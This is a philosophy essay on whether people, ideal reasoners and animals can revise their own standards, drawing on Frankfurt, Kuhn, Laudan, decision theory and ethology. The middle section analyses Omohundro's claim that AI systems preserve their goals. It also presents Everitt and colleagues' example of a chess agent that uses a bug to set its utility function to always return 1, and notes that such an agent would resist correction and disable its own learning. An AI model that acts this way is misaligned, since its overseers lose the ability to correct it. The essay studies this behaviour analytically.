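Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires has the same problem. His unwilling addict is a person because he has a desire about which of his desires should move him to act. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why it should represent the person any more than the others do. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings.

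Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the objection with hypnosis. If a hypnotist implants a second-order desire in someone, she does not become free by bringing her other desires into line with it. She might also have a third-order desire in favour of the second-order one, but the hypnotist could have implanted that too. Frankfurt replied that a person identifies with some desires. The notes point out that he then has to explain what identifying with a desire is, without appealing to a higher-order desire.

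Frankfurt later appealed to *wholeheartedness*, meaning roughly that a person has no reservations about what she wants. Patricia Greenspan remarks that he first introduced it to stop the appeals to ever higher levels, and she thinks it works better as a condition of free will than of responsibility. Frankfurt compared it to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but she may reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would agree. However, a sum has a right answer regardless of anyone's confidence, and the surgeon with the cello cannot assume that her question has one.

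Watson proposed looking instead at the kind of attitude that moves a person, rather than its level in a hierarchy. He distinguished values, which are judgements about what is worth doing, from urges, which may involve no such judgement. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking it at all worth doing. Watson added that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she can reject some only from the standpoint of others. This removes the need to appeal to ever higher levels, but the person's values still come mostly from her upbringing.

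Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a regress of principles rules out true responsibility. What someone does for a reason depends on what she is like mentally, so to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be responsible for what she is like. That means she must have chosen it, using some principles (P1). To be responsible for those, she must have chosen them in the light of further principles (P2), and so on without end. Since nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, nobody is truly responsible for anything. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a more everyday version of the argument. Heredity and early experience make people what they initially are, and if they later try to change, what they are already like will determine how they try and whether they succeed.

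Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that could make it fair to send some people to heaven and others to hell. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman attacks the premise that responsibility requires people to have created themselves. He argues that ordinary ideas about moral luck support the premise in some places and contradict it in others, so Strawson cannot use common sense to justify it.

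Strawson's argument defeats anyone who claims to have written all her own standards. Kahl doesn't need this claim, because his threshold concerns whether a system can revise its standards, not where it got them. The fourth premise, however, depends on the same idea as Strawson's regress, that whatever rests on something inherited is itself only inherited. That principle is strange, since a baker makes her bread even if she didn't make the flour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) likewise describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that don't come from manipulation or distortion. Someone could do that without having chosen any of her starting points.

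### Rebuilding at sea

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock. They stand on some planks while they replace others, and can later stand on the new planks to replace the first ones.

Every revision relies on some standard that stays fixed while the revision takes place. But as the comparison brings out, it is a mistake, though an easy one, to infer from this dilemma that the same standard stays fixed in every revision. Everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother. A critic who looks for a single L′ behind everything a person ever revises needs the stronger claim that the same standard is fixed each time. That may be true of particular people, but the critic has to show it.

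The sailors can always judge their repairs by whether the ship stays afloat, however much of it they replace at sea. It is less obvious how people can tell whether they have repaired their standards or only altered them.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman suggested an answer for rules of inference. We give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion we cannot accept, and we give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rules and particular judgements are justified when they agree after this mutual correction. John Rawls applied the method to principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the resulting agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

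Suppose the hospital board accepts a rule that counts a missed patient as five false alarms. It then considers testing for a disease that affects 2 in every 1,000 newborn babies and kills them unless they are treated within a month. For every 1,000 babies, the test finds both cases but raises 40 false alarms. Under the rule, missing both babies is only as bad as 10 false alarms, so the hospital should not test. Nobody on the board can accept this, so they amend the rule to weight a missed patient by how much early treatment would help. Later a member proposes screening everyone over 85 for a slow disease that rarely harms people of that age. Under the amended rule, the hospital should not screen them. She can find nothing wrong with the rule, so she drops the proposal. The board revised its rule because of a judgement about one case, and the member later gave up her judgement about another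 case because of the rule, so neither is simply the higher standard.

The critic may reply that the board never revised its aim of making its rules and judgements agree. He is right, and the board could fail to achieve that aim, but the aim settles very little. O'Shea reports Sharon Street's view that consistency is the only constraint that reason itself puts on people's values. A factory owner cannot consistently resolve always to maximise profit and never to profit from unsafe working conditions. When the two conflict, he has to give one up, but he will be equally consistent whichever he gives up. Street accepts that people's reasons therefore depend in the end on the values they start with.

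In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised the more worrying possibility that someone's rules and judgements could agree perfectly while he reasons badly. A gambler may believe that black is due after a long run of red, bet accordingly, and approve of the rule he is following when he states it. A defender of reflective equilibrium can ask him to consider more of what he knows, including probability theory and his record of losses. That will help if he already gives some weight to both. Someone with bad enough starting points could presumably explain them away and be in equilibrium again.

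O'Shea quotes Rawls's remark that "not everything can be constructed", since any construction begins from materials. Rawls began with the idea of citizens as free and equal, which he found in the public culture of democracies. O'Shea calls such a view moderate and thinks it avoids arbitrariness because it starts from existing materials. Rawls in effect accepts that we judge revisions by inherited standards, and he doesn't consider this a weakness.

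### When scientists change their aims

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described most scientific work as *normal science*, in which researchers solve puzzles by standards they share and do not question. If a chemist cannot get the expected result, her colleagues doubt her rather than the theory. Kuhn quotes the proverb that it is a poor carpenter who blames his tools. Normal science closely resembles what Kahl calls epistemic maintenance.

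Sometimes the unsolved puzzles pile up, scientists lose confidence, and a revolution follows. Kuhn argued that a revolution can change what scientists expect of a theory as well as which theory they accept. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, because they thought all metals contained it. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry gave a better account of weights but didn't explain the resemblance, and chemists stopped expecting a theory to do so. If each side judges by its own standards, each can conclude that its own theory is better. Kuhn compared changing sides to a conversion, and many readers concluded that his account made scientific revolutions arbitrary.

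Kuhn later denied this. He listed five values that scientists share across revolutions: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these values give scientists reasons to change sides but are not an algorithm that settles the choice. Copernicus's astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's and did not make calculation much easier, but it explained the general pattern of the planets' motions more simply. Astronomers could therefore value simplicity equally and still disagree about which system was simpler.

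Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists usually change their theories, methods or aims one at a time, and that any of the three can give a reason to change another. He thought Kuhn had made the problem look worse than it is by supposing that all three change together, which would leave scientists with nothing to judge by. Someone who compares only the beginning and end of a series of justified changes may mistake it for a single revolution.

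His main example comes from the eighteenth century, when natural philosophers generally said that science should keep to what one could infer directly from observation. But some of their most successful theories involved things nobody could observe, such as an electrical fluid. Georges-Louis Le Sage, who explained gravity by invisible particles, and David Hartley, who explained thought by tiny vibrations in the nerves, argued that it was legitimate to propose a hypothesis and test its consequences. Over the following decades this method became respectable, and scientists came to count knowledge of unobservable things among their aims.

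Laudan gives two grounds for criticising an aim. People may discover that they cannot achieve it, as they did with the hope that science would yield certainty. Or they may find that it conflicts with what they value in practice, as the official distrust of hypotheses conflicted with the theories that natural philosophers admired.

Both grounds are open to objection. The student who halves the pass mark after failing can also say that he found the old one unachievable. The scientists who gave up certainty differ from him because they had an argument that nobody could reach it, and they could still want well-tested theories. Even so, an ideal can be worth keeping though nobody will ever meet it, which is how most people think about justice. And if scientists brought their professed aims into line with what they valued in practice, a critic will say that the practical values were the real standard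 all along. Laudan can answer that those values were not fixed either, because they had changed as theories changed.

In 1988 the philosopher John Worrall objected that Laudan's account could not allow for scientific progress unless some principles of method stayed fixed. Medical trials support his objection. When doctors learned that patients can improve because they expect to, they began giving some patients dummy pills. When they learned that their own expectations also affected the results, they began concealing from themselves which patients got the dummy pills. The methods changed considerably, but each change followed from the principle that one should test a hypothesis against plausible rivals.

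Worrall is probably right about these trials, so they probably did not revise a standard in any deep sense. The dispute over unobservable things is harder to treat this way, because Le Sage and his opponents could agree to test every hypothesis against its rivals and still disagree about whether invisible particles belonged in science.

Walden describes art as a practice with even fewer fixed principles. Artists have to do something new that other people can still recognise as art, and he thinks this keeps the question of what art is permanently open. He holds that agency is similar, since other people judge whether a new way of living is sensible or silly. Artists can plainly change their standards without a single L′ that settles what they will do next. But an audience may be persuaded of nonsense, so their recognition is at best weak evidence that a change was an improvement.

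### Vague ends and half-seen values

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) argues that people can reason about final ends, the things they pursue for their own sake. Followers of Hume often deny this and hold that people can reason only about means. Richardson thinks people reason about final ends largely by *specifying* them. They replace a vague end with a more definite one and judge the result by how well it fits with their other commitments.

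This gives the birdwatcher a good reply to the critic who says she only found a better way to pursue an old goal. Caring about birds is vague enough that it could mean knowing as many kinds as possible or leaving tired ones in peace, and she had never had to choose until she stood at the hedge. If her old goal did not already rank the two, she could not have used it to choose between them. Her father shares the goal but has specified it differently for forty years. The board is in a similar position, since the aim of helping patients does not determine how much fright among healthy people is acceptable for one early diagnosis.

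Richardson's account works less well when someone abandons an end altogether. A man who was raised to avenge insults and comes to think revenge worthless has not made his old end more definite. Richardson allows that a person may drop an end because it fits so badly with his others. But then his other ends give him the reason to drop it, so the man must have acquired something, perhaps a liking for peace, that conflicts with revenge.

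In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard asks how people acquire new values. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is something in symphonies that she cannot yet hear. She does not yet value the music as she hopes to, or she would not need the class. But she wants more than an easy grade or her friends' approval, since she would mind if she passed the course and still felt nothing. Callard thinks the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that she grasps only partly and expects to understand better once she has the value it depends on.

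Callard's account also applies to Strawson's regress. Strawson assumes that a person who changes herself must do it by the principles she already has. Callard thinks the authority lies instead with the self she aspires to. The student regards her present taste as a poor guide and looks to the listener she is trying to become, who understands music better than she does. Her new value isn't arbitrary, even though it doesn't follow from her old ones.

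This fits how people acquire many values. At six, the birdwatcher probably cared more about her father's company than about chiffchaffs. But a recruit to a cult is also told that he will understand later, and after a year of hard work he may be as grateful as the music student and as sure that his earlier doubts came from ignorance. Callard can say that a symphony has something worth hearing and the cult has nothing comparable. If so, the change is justified because the value was there to be discovered. O'Shea reaches a similar position about laws. He thinks people need not make the laws they live by, because they can come to understand laws that already have authority and make them their own. Both philosophers avoid arbitrariness, but only by assuming that some standards are correct whether or not anybody has adopted them.

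### How much, and on what grounds

None of these replies shows that someone can revise all her standards at once, or revise any of them without relying on others. But they do give good reasons to think that a change can be more than maintenance even when it is judged by an inherited standard. That standard may be too vague to determine what the change should be, it may conflict with other inherited standards, or it may itself be open to later revision. The screening program's limit of five, by contrast, is precise, doesn't conflict with other standards, and isn't open to revision.

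A program could easily meet Kahl's threshold if he restated it as the absence of any standard that stays fixed through every revision. A student could set limits on missed patients, false alarms and spending, and have the program loosen the limit on false alarms when it misses too many patients, the limit on spending when it raises too many false alarms, and the limit on missed patients when it spends too much. Each limit can then change, and each change is made to meet another limit. The instruction that links the limits is fixed, but it isn't a standard, because the program cannot fall short of it. The program would run just as well if the student linked the limits in the opposite order, and it would have no more reason for its revisions than before.

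So it matters both how many of its standards a system can revise and what it can treat as grounds for revising them. Both come in degrees. Kahl says that optimisation is structurally distinct from epistemic agency, and he could keep a line of sorts between them by requiring that a system be able to revise at least one standard on grounds that its other standards supply. That line would be low, and the systems above it would differ greatly. A board that can reconsider only the weight on missed patients would be on the same side as a woman who has given up the religion, politics and profession she was brought up to, though even she will have kept some of her standards. The birdwatcher could give up counting species because she cared about birds, but it is hard to imagine what could persuade her that it no longer mattered whether the entries in her notebook were true.

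## Would a perfectly rational system ever change its standards?

A system that perfectly satisfied the usual theories of rational choice and rational belief would learn from everything it observed, but it would hardly ever have a reason to change the standards by which it chose and learned. This is surprising because people can revise some of their standards in light of others, and some people do it better than others, so one would naturally expect a perfectly rational being to do it best.

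### A hundred species or forty

Suppose the birdwatcher's father were a perfect *expected-utility maximiser*. He would have a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. For each option, he would multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. He would then pick the option with the highest total. Suppose also that his utility function counts only the new species he will see in the rest of his life.

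His daughter offers to take him to the hedge where she lost interest in lists. He foresees that the sight would affect him as it affected her, and that he would come to care only about leaving tired birds in peace. He expects to see 100 more species if he keeps his present utility function, but only 40, more or less by accident, if he adopts hers. With hers, he would also leave 500 tired birds undisturbed, and he would value that highly. But he has to choose with his present function, which gives those birds no weight, so he compares only the species counts and stays at home.

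If the hedge had only an even chance of converting him, going would be worth 70 species, and he would still refuse unless he expected more than 30 extra species there. But he avoids only evidence that would change what he wants. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a maximiser who will use it properly. The father will happily read a free report on where the rare birds are, even if it shows that his favourite marsh is hopeless.

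In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. He argues that an AI system will try to keep its utility function, since it would do worse by that function if it started maximising a different one. For example, a book-loving system would resist being given the goal of burning books if it could foresee that it would then work against what it had wanted before.

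### When a maximiser would change its goals

Omohundro allows some exceptions, which arise because a system has to store its utility function physically. A function might refer to itself, for example by scoring the total time that the stored function equals zero. A system would best satisfy that function by overwriting it with zero. Storage might also use so many resources that a system would delete parts of its function it never expected to use.

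He finds another exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. Suppose a system has 100 units of whatever it values, and a rival threatens to destroy 70 of them unless it hands over 50. A system that cares only about the units will hand over the 50, because keeping 50 is better than keeping 30. But if it had already come to value revenge, however many units it lost in taking it, and the rival could see this, the rival would not have made the threat and the system would have kept all 100. So a system that cares only about the units, and sees the threat coming, has a reason to start valuing revenge.

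That reason does not count against the old function, though, because the system judges the change entirely by how many units it will keep. Similarly, offering a man a million pounds to believe that the earth is flat gives him a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Revising a standard requires reasons against it, so Shulman's case doesn't qualify, even though the system chose its new standard itself.

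*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues more radically that rationality about means does not require a system to preserve its goals. A woman who wants to learn the cello but never practises is failing to take the means to her end. If she stops wanting to learn, she no longer has that end, so she isn't failing at anything by not practising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes an interpretation on which she could become coherent by dropping the end, intending to practise, or ceasing to believe that practice is necessary. It adds that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

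This seems right about someone whose goal lapses. It is less convincing when a person chooses to change a goal, because he chooses while he still has the old one. When the father decides whether to visit the hedge, he still wants species, and going would leave him with 60 fewer. He wouldn't mind afterwards, but he would have chosen badly by the standard he held when he chose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supports a modest version of Omohundro's claim. He finds that even if someone picked a system's basic desires at random, instrumental rationality would bias the system towards preserving them, though a bias still allows exceptions such as Shulman's.

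### Which function scores the future?

The father stayed at home because he judged his life after the hedge by the utility function he had before it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out what happens when an agent judges its future differently. In one of their models, an agent chooses at every step what to do and which utility function to have next. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

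Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that, by the original function, it would average 0.5 per step if it kept playing properly and 0.1 if it used the command and stopped caring about its moves. The table gives the value of each future, from the next step onwards, for three kinds of agent.

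| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Play on | Use the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Either its present or its changed way of choosing | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The function it has now | Its present way of choosing | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The function it has now | Its changed way of choosing | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might change itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. The realistic agent keeps playing. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself in ways that keep its actions optimal by its *original* utility function. It might rewrite itself to run faster, but not to pursue a different goal. So Omohundro's conclusion holds only if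 the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function.

The hedonistic agent gives up its standard more readily than anyone else in these examples, but this hardly makes it a better candidate for agency than the father. It would adopt the permissive function regardless of its old function or what the world was like, because the permissive function is easy to satisfy.

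The proof also depends on assumptions that exclude Omohundro's more interesting exceptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that a utility function never scores the changes an agent makes to itself, which rules out Omohundro's example of a utility function that refers to itself. They also assume that those changes do not affect what the agent observes in the world, so no rival can back off after seeing that the agent now values revenge.

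A realistic agent will resist correction if its makers got its utility function wrong. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. So giving a maximiser the power to revise its standard may not make it a reviser, because if it judges that power by its current standard, it will want to remove it.

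### Methods that recommend themselves

Standards for belief tend to resist revision in much the same way. A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for judging weather forecasts, penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

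Suppose the birdwatcher has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. She can use her own probabilities to work out the expected penalty for that credence and for others.

| Credence in rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty, if rain is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

She expects to do worse with either 0.5 or 0.9 than with the credence she has. In general, someone with credence *p* expects a credence of *x* to incur a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², which is lowest when *x* equals *p*. So whatever her credence is, she will think it the best one to have on her present evidence. She may still change her credence when she hears the forecast, but she doesn't have to change her method of forming beliefs, because it already covers what to think if the forecast is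 for rain.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis called an inductive method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method. Lewis mentions a fortune-teller who checked whether her crystal ball was reliable by looking into it, and saw the answer "Yes". But if a method rates a rival as more accurate, someone who trusts it has a good reason to switch to that rival. They should keep switching until they reach an immodest method. Lewis therefore thought that immodesty was necessary for stable trust but not sufficient for a good method.

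Li (2018), in *The Demands of Epistemic Rationality*, describes a popular view on which two people can have different standards of evidence and both be rational. Suppose a woman is offered a pill that would give her a new belief, along with a standard by which that belief fits her evidence. Defenders of this view say that she should refuse the pill, even if she admits that the new standard is as rational as her own, because by her own standard the new one is less likely to lead her to the truth. She is in the same position as the father deciding about the hedge. Li doubts that these philosophers can explain what makes a standard hers, so that she has to follow it rather than an equally rational one.

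Whether a credence is immodest also depends on the measure of accuracy. If the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, the birdwatcher would expect a penalty of 0.42 for her own credence of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a credence of 1, so she would have to think it better to be certain of rain. Most people would reject the measure rather than become certain.

Lewis reasoned similarly about a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method predicts from what a person has observed plus some number of imaginary observations. If there are two kinds of bird and the first one she sees is a chiffchaff, the method that adds one imaginary bird of each kind gives a two in three chance that the next will be a chiffchaff, while the method that adds none makes it certain. Lewis argued that, by one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, only one method in the family is immodest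 on any given evidence, and that after a single observation it is the method that adds none. He concluded that philosophers should reconsider the assumptions behind this result, such as the measure of accuracy, rather than become certain after one bird. The hospital board reasoned the same way when it judged a measure to be bad because flagging nobody scored better on it than the blood test.

### Can a method recommend its own replacement?

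Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, imagines that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. A reader complains that the editors should apply their usual rigour to magazines too. Elga rejects the complaint. If the editors recommended one toaster and also told readers to follow a rival magazine that recommended a different one, nobody could follow all of their advice. The editors therefore cannot give coherent advice about toasters while also saying that people who contradict them give better advice.

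Elga argues mainly against the view that someone should always move her opinion toward that of a trusted adviser who has the same evidence and disagrees with her. Suppose the adviser says that this view is mistaken and that she should keep her opinion. The view then requires her to move toward the adviser's opinion about the view itself, so its advice can become incoherent. Elga concludes that the view is false as it stands, but that a partial version survives. She can move toward the adviser's opinion on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

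The argument applies only to a *fundamental* method, one that a person does not use on the authority of another method. Suppose a forecaster follows whichever weather model has the best record. *In Search for Optimal Methods* calls this policy "imitate-the-best", the simplest version of an approach that applies induction to methods themselves. She can change models every month without incoherence, because she is following the same policy each time. But if the policy is her fundamental method, she cannot coherently use it to conclude that another policy is better.

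So the argument has little force against someone who checks several methods against one another and treats none as final. It also does not show whether a method is any good, since a crystal ball that always endorsed itself would be as coherent as Elga's magazine.

### Doubting one's own sums

Immodesty misleads the pilot in thin air, who has reason to distrust her own arithmetic. Suppose her calculation leaves her 99% sure that she has enough fuel. She then reads that only 60% of pilots at her altitude get such calculations right. Judging from her credence of 0.99, she expects a penalty of about 0.01 if she keeps that credence and about 0.16 if she lowers it to 0.6. By that comparison she should ignore the warning, which could lead her to run out of fuel.

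One can reply that a sensible method would have treated the altitude as evidence from the start. That method would have put her at about 0.6, and from there 0.6 looks best. But to follow it, she has to set aside a calculation that may be correct.

Christensen's *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011) discusses a similar demand in cases of disagreement. On the views he defends, someone who learns that others disagree with her must assess their beliefs without relying on her own initial reasoning about the disputed question. He argues that some of the resulting difficulties also arise for many rival views, and for accounts of how to respond to evidence of one's own malfunction in general. The pilot, for instance, has to decide how far to trust her sum without relying on it. That decision is still epistemic maintenance, but of a kind that the simple calculation of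 penalties would have discouraged.

### Possibilities nobody had listed

The calculation about rain compared credences in a possibility the birdwatcher had already thought of. Now suppose she hears an odd song from a small greenish bird. She assumes it is either a willow warbler or a chiffchaff, and she is 90% sure it is a willow warbler because no chiffchaff she knows sings like that. Then a friend mentions the Iberian chiffchaff, which she had never heard of. It looks very like the common kind but has a different song. Philosophers call becoming aware of a new possibility in this way *awareness growth*.

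The usual way of updating credences is to discard the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scale up the rest in proportion. This method cannot add a new possibility. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who work on how people should reason about possibilities they have not yet thought of, argue against any general rule that adds a possibility while keeping the old ones in the same proportions. For example, the birdwatcher had thought a willow warbler nine times as likely as any sort of chiffchaff, but now that she knows one sort of chiffchaff might sing the odd song, the odds should move towards chiffchaffs.

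Immodesty gives her no reason to resist the change. Her old credences did not cover Iberian chiffchaffs, so she could not have used those credences to calculate the expected penalty for any credence about the birds. She might have reserved 5% for "something I haven't thought of", but she would have had no idea how likely an unknown something was to sing that song.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds a related problem with goals. A utility function may refer to things in the agent's model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks those things, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it cannot make plans to achieve the goal until it has settled what the goal now means. He calls this an *ontological crisis*.

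The father could have one about species. Ornithologists once treated the Iberian chiffchaff as a form of the common chiffchaff and later classified it as a separate species, so he may have gained a bird on his list years after his holiday in Spain. He can easily accept that change. But suppose he comes to believe that there are no sharp lines between species, only populations that interbreed to varying degrees. He can no longer compare 100 species with 40, because he no longer thinks there is a definite number of species to foresee.

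He could count populations instead, or every kind of bird he can tell apart by eye, or whatever the latest official checklist recognises. These ways of counting might agree about nearly every bird he has seen so far but still give him reason to visit different places next spring. Telling him to stay as close as possible to his old goal won't help if all three are equally close to it.

De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises, and a critic will say that the procedure was the real standard all along. The crisis also falls short of revision because the father has learned only that his standard no longer applies, not that there is anything bad about it. Still, he now has to ask what he liked about counting species, and he might find that he disapproves of the reason.

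### Throwing out the model

Statisticians often abandon a model in a way that Bayesian updating does not describe. In Bayesian statistics, they start with probabilities for hypotheses and update them as data come in. Many philosophers regard this as a good account of rational learning in general. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the most successful Bayesian work does not support that philosophy. Statisticians also have to check and revise their models, and the Bayesian theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses does not cover these crucial activities.

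Suppose a statistician studies how many migrants reach a bird observatory on each of 100 autumn days. She assumes that birds arrive independently at a steady average rate and uses the counts to estimate that rate. She ends up nearly certain that it is about 4 birds a day. Updating can only change her estimate of the rate, because every hypothesis she started with was about the rate.

But 6 of the days brought 15 birds or more. If her model were right, such a day would occur about once in 50,000 days. If she used the model to simulate 1,000 autumns, only about two would contain even one such day. She concludes that the birds don't arrive independently, and builds a new model in which bad weather brings them down together.

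The statistician George Box (1982) held that Bayesian methods completely solve the problem of estimation and can help judge which of several models is more plausible. He thought they could not do the most essential part of criticising a model, because their conclusions are always conditional on the statistician's assumptions. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) traces Gelman's approach partly to Karl Popper's view that scientists should repeatedly subject their claims to strong tests. It also reports that Gelman considers his philosophy underdeveloped. Such a philosophy would have to explain, among other things, how to choose what to check. The statistician caught the problem because she looked at the busiest days, and her model would have passed if she had looked only at the average.

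A determined Bayesian could rightly say that ordinary updating would have led the statistician to the bad-weather model if she had included it among her hypotheses from the start. But nobody can list every model in advance, so she would have met the same difficulty with some other model she had left out. A critic of Kahl could make the better point that the statistician greatly revised her expectations about birds without changing her standard for models. She always thought that a good model should produce data resembling the real data, and she rejected her first model because it failed to do so.

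### Is the ideal reasoner an agent?

If agency requires revising one's standards, then the ideal expected-utility maximiser is not an agent. It changes its utility function only if doing so would serve that function, and it regards its own method of forming beliefs as the best available. In Kahl's terms, it is a maintenance system like the duck, though much better at maintenance.

This result is awkward because many economists and decision theorists model agents as maximisers. Kahl can accept it, since he already separates optimisation from epistemic agency, but he then has to accept that someone could lose their agency by becoming more rational in the economists' sense. An hour at the hedge might move the birdwatcher's father as he is now. If a course in decision theory made him perfectly consistent in his pursuit of species, he would lose his agency, because he would foresee the danger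 and stay away.

Everitt and colleagues point out that any way of behaving is optimal for some utility function. People who revise their standards can therefore be described as maximisers too, but this doesn't help, because a function written to fit whatever a person does is no more a standard than one written to fit a rolling stone.

A more promising reply is that the ideal excludes the situations in which revision would be useful. It starts with a complete and correct description of the options, including everything that might happen, and a utility for every outcome. The statistician L. J. Savage, who gave the theory one of its best-known forms in 1954, thought it suited only what he called small worlds, where a person can foresee all the relevant consequences. In a small world, the birdwatcher would already have known about Iberian chiffchaffs, and her father would already have decided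 what to count if species turned out not to exist. A system that started with all this would never need to revise its standards, but that gives nobody else a reason to avoid revising theirs.

The reply deals better with gaps in a standard than with mistakes in it. The screening program could score every available policy. Even with entirely correct figures about the patients, it would have flagged nobody, because accuracy was a bad goal. An ideal maximiser could go wrong in the same way only if a complete and consistent utility function can be mistaken. Followers of Hume say that it cannot, at least not by any standard that reason supplies. If they are right, the maximiser never revises its goals because there is nothing in them to correct. Otherwise, the father who stays at home to protect his 100 species is missing something about the birds in the hedge, and becoming a better maximiser will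 not help him find it.

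## Do any animals revise their standards?

Animals are not ideal maximisers, so arguments about ideal maximisers don't show that animals must keep the standards they start with. Whether any animal revises its standards is partly a question for experiment, though experimenters have seldom asked it in those words. They have asked whether animals can change what they do, what they want, how they weigh evidence and how they live together, but all of these can change while an animal's standards stay the same.

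### Preening and grooming

Biologists who study animals' natural behaviour class preening, bathing, stretching and shaking as *comfort* or *maintenance* behaviour. When a duck preens, it takes oil from a gland at the base of its tail, spreads it over its plumage, and draws its feathers through its bill so that their tiny hooks catch again. Kahl's philosopher could easily cite a biologist who calls this upkeep.

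But birds also preen when their feathers need no attention, sometimes in the middle of a fight. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, called such out-of-place behaviour *displacement activity*. In 1958 J. J. A. van Iersel and A. C. Bol suggested that terns do this when two conflicting tendencies hold each other back. A tern that sees something alarming as it is about to settle on its eggs tends both to sit and to flee. Either tendency alone would suppress preening, but while each restrains the other, the bird preens.

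Drakes also preen to court females. In a 1941 comparison of displays across many kinds of duck, Konrad Lorenz described how a courting mallard reaches behind his lifted wing and rattles his bill along the quills. A courting mandarin drake just touches one large orange feather that stands up from his wing. Biologists think such displays began as real preening and became signals through natural selection, which they call *ritualisation*. In one sense the standard for the movement has changed, since the mandarin's touch succeeds if it attracts a mate, even if it doesn't tidy any feathers. But no mandarin made that change, because each of them hatched with the new standard.

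Some grooming is more rigid than preening. A rat washing its face often runs through a fixed chain of about 25 movements in a few seconds. It makes quick small strokes around the nose, then uneven strokes with one paw or the other, then large strokes over the head with both paws, and then turns to lick its body. In the 1980s Kent Berridge and John Fentress found that rats kept to this order even after losing most of the feeling in their faces. Fentress had earlier found that mice whose forelimbs he had amputated soon after birth still moved their shoulders as if grooming, and shut an eye when the missing paw would have passed over it.

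These grooming chains do not even qualify as epistemic maintenance, because a mouse that is missing a paw but still makes the motions of grooming with it is very unlikely to be checking whether its face is clean. Most of a rat's grooming is less rigid and responds more to the state of its fur.

### The digger wasp

Philosophers' favourite example of a rigid animal is *Sphex*, a wasp that stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young. The wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this 40 times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist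 Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to its source. Dennett and Hofstadter got it from a popular book about the brain published in 1963 by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge apparently took it from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which described experiments that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre had published in 1879. The same paragraph of that book added that an American wasp had dragged her prey straight into her burrow after a few trials, but Wooldridge left this out.

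Fabre's own results were mixed. In some colonies the wasps never varied their routine. In another colony, the first wasp he tested seized the cricket after two or three trials and took it straight down, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre treated these clever wasps as exceptions, which suited his belief that God had created each species with fixed instincts. Keijzer points out that he gave no other reason for treating them as exceptions.

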